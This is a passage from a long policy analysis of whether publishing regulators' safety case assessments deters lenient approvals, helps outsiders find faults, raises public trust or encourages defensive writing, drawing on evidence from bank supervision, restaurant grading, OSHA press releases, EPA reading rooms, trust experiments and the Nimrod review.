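| The fault is hard to see | 80% | 5% | 50% | 2% | 0.4 | Yes |
| Nobody listens to critics | 90% | 90% | 5% | 4.05% | 0.81 | Yes |

In the last row, readers are almost certain to find the fault, but the assessor can still ignore it with little risk. The product of the three chances can't exceed the smallest of them, so a regulator that publishes everything but doesn't respond to anyone gains very little deterrence.

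More readers help with the first two steps. If ten specialists read the assessment independently and each has a 5 per cent chance of spotting a well-hidden fault, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. In practice they would not be fully independent, because few people are qualified, as the Belgian reactor dispute showed, and specialists with the same training tend to miss the same things. Having more readers also doesn't make the regulator more likely to listen to them.

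Even without publication, a lenient assessor has some chance of being exposed, because colleagues review the work and an accident would lead to an inquiry. Publication deters leniency only to the extent that it makes exposure more likely, and it can only deter an assessor who knows about the fault. Ayres and Braithwaite noted that regulators may come to share a company's outlook without the company spending anything to persuade them. Such an assessor sees no fault and so doesn't fear exposure. Publication won't deter this mistake, though an outsider might still catch it.

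### The argument over secret safety cases

Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, argued that secrecy leaves offshore oil companies unaccountable. After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded during an oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, the presidential commission that investigated recommended that the United States adopt something like the North Sea's safety case approach. Steinzor objected in a 2011 essay for the Center for Progressive Reform, *Deepwater Horizon Spill Commission Waivers on Self-Regulation*. Only the company's consultants and senior managers, an assigned official and, in limited circumstances, a worker representative can see a whole British offshore safety case. She wanted such documents open to the public and to overseers who could hold companies and regulators to them.

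Her objection to secrecy was part of a broader complaint that safety cases amount to self-regulation. The American offshore regulator had 55 inspectors for 3,500 facilities, so it could not check whether companies were following their plans. She also cited HSE's inspections of 100 offshore installations in Britain, which found more than half of them in poor physical condition. Ventilation systems meant to keep dangerous gases away from people failed 64 per cent of HSE's tests. At many installations the performance standards, a basic part of a safety case, were generic rather than written for that installation.

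This evidence shows that a regulator can accept a safety case for an installation in bad repair, but not that secrecy was the cause. HSE found these problems itself and criticised the industry's excuses for them, which is not how a captured regulator behaves. But because the safety cases were secret, outsiders could not judge whether HSE should have found them sooner.

Steinzor's best example of faults that ordinary readers could catch is BP's plan for dealing with an oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The plan discussed the effects on walruses, which do not live there, and listed a dead man among the experts to call. The Associated Press reported these mistakes only after the Deepwater Horizon spill.

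Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist who studies industrial accidents, defended safety case regulation to an American audience in *Explaining "Safety Case"* (2012). He denied that it leaves companies to regulate themselves. A company has to convince the regulator before it can operate, and most safety case regimes also impose a general duty to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. If a company proposes a weak technical standard, the regulator can reject it for that reason alone.

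Hopkins made this defence conditional on the regulator being competent, independent and well funded. As an example of what happens otherwise, he cited the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. The Royal Air Force had prepared a safety case that missed the hazards behind the crash, and had approved it internally without challenge from an outside regulator. Hopkins also wanted companies to involve their workers in writing safety cases and inspectors to consult elected worker representatives, though he mentioned that unions often complain that this does not work well.

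Hopkins's paper does not discuss whether safety cases or assessments should be confidential, so it would be wrong to cite it in defence of secrecy. Everything he asks for is compatible with publication. The omission still weakens his argument. If a safety case regime works only when the regulator is competent and independent, the public needs some way to tell whether the regulator is both, and reading its assessments is an obvious one.

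Neither of them had much evidence on results. Hopkins cited a 2006 study, commissioned by HSE, that found no direct evidence that Britain's onshore safety case rules had reduced the risk of major accidents. Its researchers added that such accidents are too rare for statistics to show an effect. Comparing accident rates under secret and published assessments would fail for the same reason, so the useful measurements come from industries where regulators make many more decisions.

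### Bank supervisors before and after 1989

American bank regulators can order a bank to correct dangerous practices, such as holding too little capital or managing its loans badly. They have issued these orders since 1966 but did not have to publish them until August 1989. In 1985, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and supervises many banks, proposed publishing them. Only 57 of the 768 letters it received about the idea were in favour, and the proposal stalled. Then hundreds of savings institutions failed, and Congress made publication compulsory.

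In *Observing Enforcement*, Kleymenova and Tomy (2022) studied how publishing enforcement orders changed bank regulators' behaviour. To identify orders that had been secret, they collected the notices that regulators had to publish after 1989 whenever they lifted an old order. Each notice named the bank and gave the date of the original order. They also found some orders from 1983 and 1984 in the National Archives. They then compared the secret orders with those that regulators published up to 1997.

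A simple count of orders would be misleading, since many banks were in trouble around 1990. In *Regulators' Disclosure Decisions*, an early draft of the study, Kleymenova and Tomy (2019) therefore estimated each bank's chance of receiving its first order in a given quarter, taking into account its size, capital, bad loans, profits and liquid assets. They wanted to find out whether regulators treated similar banks differently once the public could see the orders.

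Bank regulators became stricter after 1989, issuing more orders and acting sooner. They also relied more on information that the public could see. Chicago Booth's *Banking Regulators Operate Differently under Public Scrutiny* cites a later version of the study, which compared banks at the 75th percentile for bad loans with banks at the 25th. The banks with more bad loans were 1.48 times as likely to receive an order before publication and 1.75 times as likely afterwards. The orders also became harder to read, used more standard phrases and grew 46 per cent longer.

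It is hard to say whether relying on public information improves regulation. It makes regulators more consistent and lets them defend their decisions to anyone. But bank examiners are useful partly because they can see things that outsiders can't. A nuclear inspector who expects public criticism might put more effort into checking that a site meets published numerical limits, and less into pursuing a well-founded suspicion that its managers are careless.

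The 1989 law that required publication also gave regulators wider enforcement powers (Willardson and Brunmeier 2006, *Changes Resulting from FIRREA and FDICIA*). According to the Minneapolis Fed's *Are Banking Regulators Tough Enough?*, court decisions favoured regulators and the agencies were taking a harder line in public. With new powers and a banking crisis to deal with, regulators would probably have become stricter even without publication. In the working-paper version of the study, Kleymenova and Tomy (2021) tested whether the crisis or competition from savings institutions could explain the results, and found that the results held up.

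The best evidence that publicity mattered comes from local newspapers. In counties with higher news circulation, regulators were 40 per cent more likely to issue orders than before 1989 and acted 31 per cent faster. Changes in the law and the courts were nationwide, so they don't easily explain why regulators became stricter where circulation was higher. These counties may differ in other ways, but the pattern is what we would expect if regulators cared about who might read their orders. The draft found that local papers covered only about one order in ten, so the possibility of coverage was apparently enough to influence regulators.

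The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. The notices reveal only secret orders that were still in force when the law changed, so short-lived orders from the mid-1980s are missing. This makes the earlier regulators look less active than they were. The draft's estimate that similar banks were five times as likely to receive an order after 1989 is therefore probably too high.

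Stricter supervision is better only if regulators pick the right banks. In the draft, an order became a much stronger predictor of bank failure once orders were published, which could mean that regulators had become better at finding weak banks. But depositors could now read the orders, and some withdrew their money. Banks under published orders were 36 to 45 per cent more likely to fail than banks under secret ones, and failed nearly nine months earlier, even though their capital improved. The publicity may have caused some of these failures. Other banks may have been beyond saving, in which case a quick failure was better than a slow one.

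Safety regulators needn't worry about that last effect, since a reactor does not become more dangerous when people read that it has a fault. In another respect, the comparison is too favourable to publication. Banks publish regular financial figures, so outsiders could notice that a bank was full of bad loans and ask why the regulator had done nothing, but they know much less about the condition of an oil platform.

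### Restaurant inspectors and their grades

Publicity can also make inspectors more lenient, because it gives companies more reason to fight a bad result. Many American cities and counties make restaurants display a letter grade from their latest hygiene inspection. *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, examines more than 700,000 inspections in ten places and focuses on San Diego and New York.

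In San Diego almost every restaurant had an A, which Ho attributed to grade inflation, although restaurants might have cleaned up to earn their grades. New York's grades varied more but were not much more informative, because inspectors scored inconsistently and a good score did not meaningfully predict how clean the restaurant would be later. Ho found no discernible fall in food poisoning after New York began posting letter grades in 2010. He also found that disputes over grades were diverting inspections from restaurants that posed greater hazards.

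The calculation about leniency helps explain this, because publication raises p but can also raise B, the benefit of being lenient. A restaurant owner who would accept a private B grade may argue with the inspector about a public one, and leniency spares the inspector that argument. Suppose that L is 20 and publication raises p from 2 to 10 per cent, so that p × L rises from 0.4 to 2. If B stays at 1, the inspector becomes strict, but if the arguments raise B to 3, the inspector remains lenient.

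Other research on grading is more favourable. *Is Public Grading Worth the Costs?* found that New York restaurants' inspection scores improved and their fines fell under the policy. That may well reflect cleaner kitchens, but the scores come from the inspectors whose consistency Ho questioned. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie found in an influential 2003 study that grading in Los Angeles had reduced hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 per cent. *The False Promise of Simple Information Disclosure* later challenged that finding, using more than five times as much hospital data.

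Unlike a safety case assessment, a letter grade gives no reasons. Somebody who sees an A on a restaurant door cannot tell whether the inspector was lenient. Ho could tell only because he had detailed inspection records, and he recommended making such records available so that experts could check the inspectors' work. His findings therefore support publishing more than a grade. If ONR published only the green and amber ratings from its Sizewell C reports, it would invite the same arguments over grades without letting anyone check the ratings.

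Lenient decisions are also easier to trace in bank supervision than in restaurant inspection. When a bank fails, it is easy to find out who supervised it and whether they had acted. When someone gets food poisoning, they often can't say which meal caused it, let alone which inspector passed the kitchen. Bank supervisors therefore have much more reason to fear exposure. A major accident at a nuclear plant or oil platform would be at least as easy to trace as a bank failure, but it is so unlikely in any one inspector's career that the prospect can't do much to keep them strict from day to day. Safety regulators therefore depend more than bank supervisors do on readers who can find a fault before anything goes wrong.

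### Press releases about workplace violations

Publicity can improve safety without changing the regulator, if companies take more care to avoid bad publicity. In 2009, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began sending local media and trade publications press releases about employers that had committed serious violations. It generally did so when the fine was at least $40,000, according to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’* (2020).

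The economist Matthew Johnson used this threshold to measure the effect in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). An employer fined $41,000 has probably behaved much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release. If other workplaces nearby improve more after the $41,000 fine, the press release is the likely reason, provided OSHA did not deliberately push fines to one side of the threshold.

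Johnson found that after OSHA issued a press release, other workplaces complied much better and had fewer injuries. Duke University, where he works, puts the improvement in compliance at 73 per cent. OSHA would have needed 210 more inspections to achieve as much as it did with one press release. Inspectors find violations only at the workplaces they visit, and a press release might affect which ones they visit, so Johnson had to allow for this. The fall in injuries makes it more likely that the workplaces became safer.

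Employers seem to have worried mainly about how their own workers would react. Johnson told the American Economic Association that the decline of unions and local newspapers might therefore weaken the effect.

The study doesn't show whether OSHA's inspectors became stricter or more accurate, so it can't settle the question about capture. It does suggest that regulators should consider readers in other companies. A nuclear regulator has far fewer companies to influence than OSHA, and most of its published assessments end in approval, so they are unlikely to frighten companies in the same way, but companies can still learn from them. For example, a company planning a nuclear site in Britain can read in the 2022 report on Sizewell C that ONR withheld a licence partly because of a shareholder agreement, and write its own agreement differently before it applies.

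## Who reads published assessments and whether they raise trust

Outsiders can deter a regulator from being lenient, or catch its mistakes, only if they read the assessments it publishes. The United States government counts the readers of one kind of safety document and has found hardly any.

### Worst-case scenarios in American reading rooms

American companies that handle large amounts of dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency a risk management plan for preventing and responding to accidents. Part of the plan, the off-site consequence analysis, estimates how far harm from an accident could spread beyond the site, including in the worst case. In 1999 Congress restricted access to this part because it feared that criminals would use it. The public can still read it on paper in 55 reading rooms in federal buildings.

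EPA's *Distribution of Offsite Consequence Analysis Information*, a 2025 filing about the paperwork involved, reports 36 visits to the agency's headquarters reading room in Washington in 2022–2024, or one a month. Another passage gives the same figure for the headquarters and regional rooms together. The national total is small either way, because most visits take place at headquarters. A visitor can look up at most 10 sites a month, so the 36 visits covered at most 360 plans. EPA expects to spend 55 hours a year training reading-room staff and 24 hours serving visitors.

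State and local agencies may also let people read the scenarios. EPA contacted several of them for earlier versions of the filing, and none had recorded a visit. But local agencies don't have to keep records, so they may have had a few visitors they didn't record.

The rules probably put many people off. Visitors to a federal room must show photo identification and sign a statement that they have not passed the monthly limit. They can read the pages but can't photocopy them. Everywhere except headquarters in Washington, they also need an appointment, and to get one they must give their name, their telephone number and the sites that interest them. The appointment rule can't explain the low count at headquarters, but the identity checks and the copying ban apply there too. The ban is likely to deter the most useful readers, such as an engineer who wants to check a calculation or a reporter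 who needs to show an editor the page.

Much of the other information in the plans is easier to get. EPA's *How to Access Risk Management Plan Information* describes an online tool that, as of January 2025, showed which substances a site held, its accident history and its emergency arrangements. An independent website called Right-to-Know also publishes data from the plans, and EPA believes it has greatly reduced visits to the reading rooms and made most of them unnecessary. That may be right, but EPA gives no user numbers for the tool or the website, so it is unclear whether readers moved online or lost interest. EPA also raised its forecast for the federal rooms from 10 visits a year to 12, which would be surprising if demand were falling.

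EPA assumes that people make 322 queries a year to an online service that tells them whether a chemical accident could reach a given address, about 27 times the number of visits to the federal reading rooms. The ratio is rough because the 322 is an old estimate carried forward, but it suggests, unsurprisingly, that more people want to know whether they live in a danger zone than want to study the analysis behind it. Officials and other approved users can get the restricted data online, and 114 of them registered to do so over the three years, three times the number of reading-room visits.

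We can't use the American count to estimate how many people read about Sizewell C, because a risk management plan is the company's own document, without a regulator's judgement of it, and anyone can download an ONR assessment without showing identification. The count does show that a government can make a document legally public and still have almost nobody read it.

### Comments on Australian drilling plans

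Australia makes access much easier and asks readers for specific input. Before an oil company drills or surveys offshore, the National Offshore Petroleum Safety and Environmental Management Authority (NOPSEMA) must accept its environment plan. The plan is similar to a safety case in that the company must show it will reduce risks to the environment to a level that is acceptable and as low as reasonably practicable.

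NOPSEMA used to publish only a summary of each plan. In 2018 the Australian government drafted rules that would make it publish the whole plan when the company submitted it and again after acceptance. The law firm HWL Ebsworth's *Offshore oil and gas projects* explains that the aim was to strengthen community confidence, after NOPSEMA had heard that its decisions were not transparent enough. For exploratory drilling and seismic surveys, the draft gave the public 30 days to comment. The company would then have to respond in writing, and NOPSEMA's 30 days to assess the plan would start only when it had both the plan and the response. The published version would leave out personal information, correspondence from earlier consultations and anything that people consulted had marked as sensitive.

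In the present system, too, the public comments before NOPSEMA assesses a plan. NOPSEMA warns readers that it has only checked the plans on its consultation page administratively and has not assessed them. In late 2025 the page listed five plans for drilling or seismic surveys, with closing dates from June 2025 to January 2026. One was a proposal by the oil company Santos to drill up to seven wells in the Bedout Basin.

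The page gives the closing dates but not the number of comments, and a total would be hard to interpret. NOPSEMA may learn less from a thousand copies of a campaign letter than from one letter by a marine biologist who knows where whales feed. The timing of comments and the duty to respond to them matter more than the number, because a single good comment reaches the company and the regulator before either has committed itself. Readers usually see an ONR assessment after the decision is made. But Australians who comment at this stage can't yet criticise the regulator's reasoning.

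### How many readers are enough

Who reads an assessment matters far more for finding faults than how many people read it. Suppose a specialist has a 30 per cent chance of noticing a certain fault and a lay reader has a one in 10,000 chance. Three specialists working independently would find it 66 per cent of the time, compared with only about 26 per cent for 3,000 lay readers. These figures are invented, but in the Belgian reactor dispute too, a handful of corrosion specialists raised the argument that mattered.

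Journalists and trade unions can give a small readership more influence. A reporter who doesn't understand the metallurgy can call someone who does, and a union may have members who know that a valve described in an assessment has been stuck for months. Publication can also have a deterrent effect with few readers. American bank regulators seem to have become stricter once their orders were public, although local papers covered only about one order in ten.

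A small readership is easily lost. If three people in a country can follow an assessment, one may retire and another may take a consulting contract with the licensee. All three may also choose to read about a famous reactor, leaving nobody to read about an ageing chemical store. With twelve visits a year to the EPA's reading rooms across the United States, the managers of any particular plant have almost no reason to expect anyone to read about it. Low readership is therefore tolerable if the right people read the important documents, and a regulator can ask them whether they do.

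The fact that a few experts read published assessments isn't evidence that publication builds broad public trust, which is ONR's main stated aim. Most people will never open an assessment. A commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, which campaigns for more open government, describes the intended public for such documents as often "distracted, indifferent, and disengaged".

People who never read a published assessment might still trust a regulator more because they know they could read one. Grimmelikhuijsen, Piotrowski and Van Ryzin (2020), in *Latent transparency and trust in government*, tested this idea in two survey experiments on the public's right to government information. They expected awareness of the right to raise trust in government agencies, but found no relationship or a slightly negative one. If publication does raise trust, it is probably because people see some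 of the content or hear about it from someone who has.

### What the trust experiments found

Several experiments have shown people the content directly. Grimmelikhuijsen, Porumbescu and colleagues (2013) recruited 381 students in the Netherlands and 279 in South Korea for *A Cross-National Comparative Experiment on the Effect of Transparency on Trust*. The Dutch students answered questions about how their local government dealt with air pollution, and the Koreans about how their national government dealt with identity theft. Some students first read a website about the policy, while a control group read nothing. All then rated the government's competence, benevolence and honesty from 1 to 5.

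There were three experiments in each country. In the first, students read a complete account of how the government reached its decision. In the second, they read a balanced description of the policy that included its weaknesses. In the third, they read about either good or bad results. The table shows the average rating for competence.

| What students read | Dutch control group | Dutch readers | Korean control group | Korean readers |
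|---|---|---|---|---|
| How the government decided | 3.38 | 3.28 | 2.66 | 1.73 |
| The policy, with its weaknesses | 3.22 | 3.02 | 2.37 | 1.97 |
| Good results | 3.15 | 3.23 | 2.93 | 3.23 |
| Bad results | 3.15 | 3.07 | 2.93 | 1.87 |

South Korean students rated the government's competence 0.93 points lower when they read about the decision, 0.40 lower when they read about the policy and 1.06 lower when they read about bad results. No Dutch group differed significantly from its control group. Ratings of honesty and benevolence did not change significantly in either country.

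Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues suggested that people who expect their rulers to be powerful and capable are more disappointed when they see them at work. They also offered a simpler explanation, that the Dutch were more used to open government and to critical reporting about it. The experiment can't show which explanation is right, because the countries also differed in the topic and the level of government. The groups were also small, with only 17 Koreans reading about the bad results and 19 in the control group for that experiment. Because the control groups read nothing, some of the Korean drop may have come from the subject itself. South Korea had recorded more than a million identity thefts in a decade, and reading about the subject could have reminded participants of them.

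A later experiment is closer to the question about safety regulators. In *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?*, Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues surveyed 1,546 people chosen to resemble the Dutch adult population. Each person was assigned to read about a regulator of financial markets, health care or schools. A control group read only a general description of the regulator. The others also read that the regulator had caught an organisation breaking the rules, given it a second chance and later punished it. Some of them learned how the regulator had reached the decision to punish, some learned why, some both and some neither.

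People who read about the decision trusted the regulator more than the control group did. The effect was small (a partial η² of 0.020, or about 2 per cent of the variation in trust) and was significant for the health and schools regulators but not for the financial one. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues thought people might find it harder to relate to a regulator in an abstract and technical field. If so, a nuclear regulator should expect to gain little trust from publishing.

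Across the three regulators, people who read the reasons for the punishment trusted the regulator no more than the other groups who had read about the decision. Reasons raised trust only for the schools regulator, perhaps because fining a school could hurt its pupils and so needed more justification. An assessment adds reasons to a bare announcement, so this result gives only weak support to the idea that publishing assessments builds trust.

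Openness may have contributed little even to the small overall gain. Everyone outside the control group learned that the regulator had punished an offender, and people in the study generally preferred punishment to second chances, so they may have trusted the regulator because it looked tough. Most published safety case assessments end in approval, so they won't necessarily get the same reaction. The three regulators also paid for the data and employed some of the study's authors. This doesn't seem to have biased the study much, since it included a disappointing result for the financial regulator.

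*Regulators as guardians of trust* used a much larger Dutch sample (5,303 people) to test a slightly different question, whether a regulator's disclosures about companies affect trust in the whole sector. The effect was positive but modest, and it depended on circumstances.

Secrecy may reduce trust more than openness increases it. *Transparency and trust*, which reports three experiments on online disclosure, describes transparency as a "hygiene factor", meaning that people don't reward a government for transparency but may trust the government less if its transparency disappoints them. *Estimating the causal effect of transparency on policy evaluations* reports a survey experiment in which people thought less of an EU-US trade agreement if it had been negotiated in secret, whatever the outcome. On this evidence, HSE might lose some trust by keeping offshore assessments confidential, but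 might not gain much by adding detail to assessments that were already public.

### When people accept a decision

Jenny de Fine Licht, a political scientist at the University of Gothenburg, has studied when openness makes people more willing to accept a decision. Acceptance differs from trust, since people can accept a ruling from an official they dislike.

De Fine Licht's *Transparency actually* reports an experiment with 1,099 people. Those who believed a decision had been transparent thought it fairer and accepted it more readily. But their belief depended largely on cues, such as outside sources' statements about how open the process had been, and less on its actual openness. Actual transparency had no direct effect on acceptance. This makes the few expert readers of safety assessments more important, because the public will mostly judge an assessment by what those readers report. It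 also tempts regulators to seem open without being open, because a reputation for openness brings much of the benefit by itself.

In another experiment, with 1,032 people, de Fine Licht compared two kinds of decision (summarised by the IBM Center for The Business of Government, 2014). One was a plan to close a library and give the money to a non-profit organisation. The other was a plan to build pedestrian crossings instead of traffic barriers, which put people's safety at stake. When officials made the whole process public, people accepted the library decision even if they disagreed with it, but they became more willing to protest about the road decision. They were less likely to protest about the road decision if officials explained their reasons only afterwards.

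De Fine Licht's explanation is that people find it taboo to weigh lives against money, and full openness lets them watch officials do it. Safety regulators make this trade-off routinely. When a company must reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, at some point the next safety measure costs too much for what it would achieve. Honest assessors will sometimes have to admit that, and some readers will be upset.

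The results support publishing assessments more than publishing drafts and minutes. *Does transparency generate legitimacy?* describes experiments on decisions in schools, in which people accepted the procedure more readily when they learned the reasons for a decision, even if the decision-makers had met behind closed doors. Opening the meetings increased acceptance more than giving reasons did only if the discussion was close to ideal, with respectful and rational argument. De Fine Licht's dissertation, *Magic Wand or Pandoras Box?*, sums up five papers and concludes that giving justifications could increase acceptance as much as more demanding kinds of openness, or even more.

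That gives regulators who want public acceptance a reason to prefer decision transparency, but it isn't evidence that decision transparency improves scrutiny. People who protest when they see how officials weighed safety against cost may have noticed a bad decision. The American hearings on emergency core cooling didn't increase public acceptance of the interim criteria, but they exposed a disagreement among the regulator's own specialists.

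### O'Neill's objection and warranted trust

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill questioned the link between transparency and trust in her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, before any of these experiments. In a passage that Nguyen quotes in *Transparency is Surveillance*, she argued that people who know that everything they write will become public "may massage the truth". Head teachers, for example, may write bland references that give employers no information. The public then has more documents but less reason to believe them, so transparency can make an institution less trustworthy.

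O'Neill later returned to the subject in *Transparency and the Ethics of Communication*. She observed that many British institutions had come under transparency requirements over the previous 15 years and that people apparently trusted them less. She considered that transparency might not make institutions more trustworthy, that it might do so without making people trust them more, or that the evidence of declining trust might be misleading. She was right to separate these questions, but a fall in trust over 15 years has too many possible causes to establish which explanation is correct.

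The PHG Foundation (2023), a British health policy think tank, draws on O'Neill in a report about explaining medical algorithms. The report argues that institutions often release masses of information without considering who will read it, and that this is a poor substitute for communication. The same criticism applies to publishing a technical assessment that nobody living near the plant can follow, though a short plain-language summary would help.

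O'Neill's argument is weaker where readers can check what they are told. A head teacher can safely write a bland reference because the employer has no other information about the pupil. But if an inspector wrongly writes that a pressure vessel meets a numerical limit, a specialist with the data can find the error. Publication is therefore more likely to make a regulator trustworthy if competent people read its assessments and have access to the licensee's evidence.

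Philosophers distinguish trust from warranted trust, which is justified or well grounded. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the danger of trusting is small or absent when trust is warranted in this sense. Trust in a safety regulator is warranted if there is good evidence that the regulator judges safety cases competently and honestly. An opinion poll can measure trust, but finding out whether that trust is warranted requires examining the regulator's work.

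A rise in average trust is therefore a poor measure of success. For example, five careful and five careless regulators might each be trusted by 60 per cent of the public. If publication raises trust in the careful ones to 75 per cent and lowers it in the careless ones to 45 per cent, the average stays at 60, even though people have become much better at telling the two groups apart. If publication instead raises trust in all ten to 70 per cent, the average rises even though people can distinguish them no better than before.

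The discouraging Korean findings look fairly healthy in one respect, because students' opinions followed the evidence. They rated the government's competence at 3.23 after reading about good results and 1.87 after reading about bad ones, whereas the Dutch ratings hardly differed, at 3.23 and 3.07. The most worrying result comes from experiments in which police explained an algorithm's recommendations to the public. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (Nieuwenhuizen, Meijer and colleagues, 2025) found that any form of explanation increased trust, and suggests that people may respond to the effort of explaining, whatever the explanation is like. If that applies to safety assessments, a regulator could gain as much trust from a poor assessment as from a good one.

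Warranted trust bears directly on scrutiny because it depends on how well the regulator assesses safety cases. Ordinary trust affects scrutiny indirectly and can strengthen or weaken it. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues note that the public is more likely to follow the recommendations of a regulator it trusts, which may put companies under more pressure to comply. A worker may also be more willing to report a fault to an inspector she trusts. But a satisfied public asks fewer questions, and a regulator that judges its openness by surveys has a reason to publish reassuring documents.

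There is still a moral case for publication. In *Trust Is Not a Communication Strategy* (2026), the bioethicist Bryn Williams-Jones argues that transparency is first of all something institutions owe the public, and that treating it as a means of winning trust gets the ethics backwards. On this view, people who live beside a reactor should be able to learn why the regulator considers it safe, even if few of them ask and those who do come away less confident. That is a good reason to publish, but it doesn't make the assessment any better.

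Most people can't judge an assessment themselves and have to rely on experts, unions and reporters for the technical part. They can still reason about regulation. Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues mention focus groups on health and safety regulation in which people knew little about what regulators did but could form a reasoned view of what regulators ought to do. A regulator could test whether publication earns it warranted trust by giving some experts, unions and reporters a sound assessment and others a version with a serious gap in the argument. If both groups came away equally confident, a rise in the regulator's poll ratings would be very weak evidence that the trust was warranted.

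## Whether publication makes documents defensive

Defensive writing means wording a document to protect its author from blame or legal action instead of to inform its reader. O'Neill's head teachers wrote bland references because they expected other people to read them, and inspectors could do the same with assessments that will be published. If they do, outsiders may get an assessment that is less informative than the one the regulator would have kept in its files.

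### One finding, written twice

An assessor writing for publication imagines a hostile reader, such as the licensee's lawyer or an inquiry after an accident. The assessor softens any doubt, because it might look like an accusation against the licensee or proof that the regulator knew of a danger and let the plant run. The assessor also adds caveats, since each takes only a minute to write and might help later, and includes extra material to show that the team overlooked nothing. If a judgement still looks risky, the assessor shares it by phone or in a private note instead.

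Suppose an inspector has checked a backup generator at a nuclear plant. In a private file, she might write:

> The generator failed to start in 3 of 40 tests last year. The safety case assumes 1 failure in 100. I don't believe that figure, and I suspect the company is putting off a new starter motor to save money. It should not restart the reactor until it has replaced the motor. I haven't checked the other generator.

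If she is writing defensively for publication, this might become:

> The licensee supports its reliability claim for standby generation with a programme of regular testing. We noted a number of start failures during the period. On the basis of the sample we examined, and subject to the limitations in section 4, we consider that the claim would benefit from further substantiation. The licensee has committed to reviewing its maintenance arrangements. Responsibility for safety remains with the licensee.

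The second version contains nothing false, but readers can't check it. An engineer could use the figures in the first to work out that a generator as reliable as the company claims would fail three or more of 40 tests less than 1 per cent of the time. The second version also leaves out the advice against restarting and doesn't mention that the inspector never looked at the other generator. Its one improvement is to drop her guess about the company's motives, for which she gave no evidence.

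### Long documents that the public never sees

Publicity does not seem to be the main cause of defensive writing. If it were, confidential documents should be short and frank, but British offshore safety cases are confidential and long. The Hazards Forum's *Risk, Regulation and Innovation*, an account of a June 2026 meeting of about 30 senior practitioners and regulators, puts them at 400 to 800 pages. Very few of the workers they are meant to protect will read one.

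The Hazards Forum considers that companies write safety cases of several hundred pages to satisfy a regulator, although a good safety case for something as complicated as an oil platform might need that many. According to the Forum, companies increasingly take "as low as reasonably practicable" to mean as low as the regulator will permit. Different inspectors reach different conclusions about the same installation, and only the company suffers if it guesses wrong, so doing more than the law requires may be rational. Companies are also reluctant to revise a safety case because that reopens settled questions, so pages that once helped to win approval tend to stay in.

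The safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft had even fewer readers. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, reviewed the 2006 Nimrod crash, which killed 14 people. His 2009 report listed the common failings of poor safety cases, and ONR reproduces the list in its guide for inspectors. Some safety cases were long and repetitive because consultants wanted to justify their invoices or give the report a "thud factor". Others existed only for compliance and tended to give whatever answer the customer wanted. Publicity can't explain these failings in the Nimrod's case, because the full safety case was accessible only from a single computer terminal at the defence company BAE Systems, and operators at RAF Kinloss did not know that the original existed.

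Authors also soften their doubts even when the public won't read what they write. The guide repeats a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, about the "apologetic safety case", which avoids uncomfortable truths so that the developer doesn't have to face a redesign. ONR also warns of a "good news culture", in which a safety case underplays difficulties or argues them away. These warnings describe faults that experienced reviewers have noticed, but give no figures on how common they are.

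In nuclear power, where ONR publishes its assessments, critics also blame the approval process. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce (2025), which the Prime Minister commissioned, complained in its interim report of duplication, excessive bureaucracy and a culture of risk aversion. It traced some of the risk aversion to disagreement over what "reasonably practicable" means, but it listed the regulators' transparency among their strengths. The taskforce aimed to make projects faster and cheaper, and it heard from many operators, who would probably have mentioned publicity if they thought it added much to their paperwork.

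The Taskforce then called for a fundamental reset of how companies develop safety cases. ONR responded in June 2026 by merging two of its guides into one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* describes the goal as practical documents that operators use, rather than ones written mainly to satisfy regulatory process. The new guide still allows ONR to publish its assessments of the safety reviews that sites carry out every ten years or so, so ONR apparently doesn't see publication as the problem.

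The approval process and the fear of blame can therefore make documents bulky even when they are not published, though publication might make them worse. The length of Sizewell C's public environmental impact assessment, 44,000 pages according to the Hazards Forum, is not evidence that it does, because that assessment covers far more than a platform's safety case. Unlike the companies that write these documents, a regulator does not have to get its own assessment approved, so publicity could account for a larger share of any defensive writing in it.

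### How courts reward long warnings

Publicly traded American companies must describe their main risks in their annual reports. Their regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), tells them to be concise and specific, with little success. Deloitte and USC Marshall's *Largest Companies View AI as a Risk Multiplier* (2024) found that large companies' risk disclosures were still getting longer four years after the SEC changed its rules to shorten them.

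Under a 1995 law, a company whose forecast turns out wrong can get a shareholder lawsuit dismissed early if it published "meaningful" warnings with the forecast. A judge decides whether the warnings were good enough. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (Cazier, McMullin and Treu, 2021) compares the warnings that judges accepted with those they rejected.

The study's 2018 working paper covers 144 lawsuits and 231 annual reports. The researchers measured how long each company's risk disclosure was, how many specific names and figures it contained, and how much of its wording was standard in the industry. They controlled for company size, industry and riskiness. Judges were 7.6 per cent less likely to find a disclosure inadequate if it was at the 75th percentile for length instead of the 25th. They were 13.7 per cent less likely to do so if it was at the 75th percentile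 for vagueness instead of the 25th. Standard wording made no clear difference to their rulings.

The judges' opinions suggest why. Their most common reason for rejecting a disclosure was that it left out an important risk, which a long, vague list is less likely to do. One judge supported a ruling in favour of the electronics company Motorola by noting that its risk factors extended "beyond eight pages". Cazier and colleagues also found that when a court accepts a company's wording, other companies in its industry borrow it more often.

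The SEC's own reviewers were less influenced by length. Across 33,725 annual disclosures, longer ones were no less likely to attract a letter of criticism, and those that resembled other disclosures in the industry were only about 0.5 per cent less likely to. In a sample of 200 letters, the SEC asked companies to add a risk in 57 and to remove one in only 7, so a company that wants to avoid such letters has little reason to cut anything.

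The researchers warn that these links may not be causal, since longer disclosures could be better in ways the study did not measure. The court sample includes only companies that shareholders had sued. Because every disclosure was public, the study can't separate the effect of publicity from that of liability. AI developers sometimes write both public and private versions of a risk report, which allows a more direct comparison.

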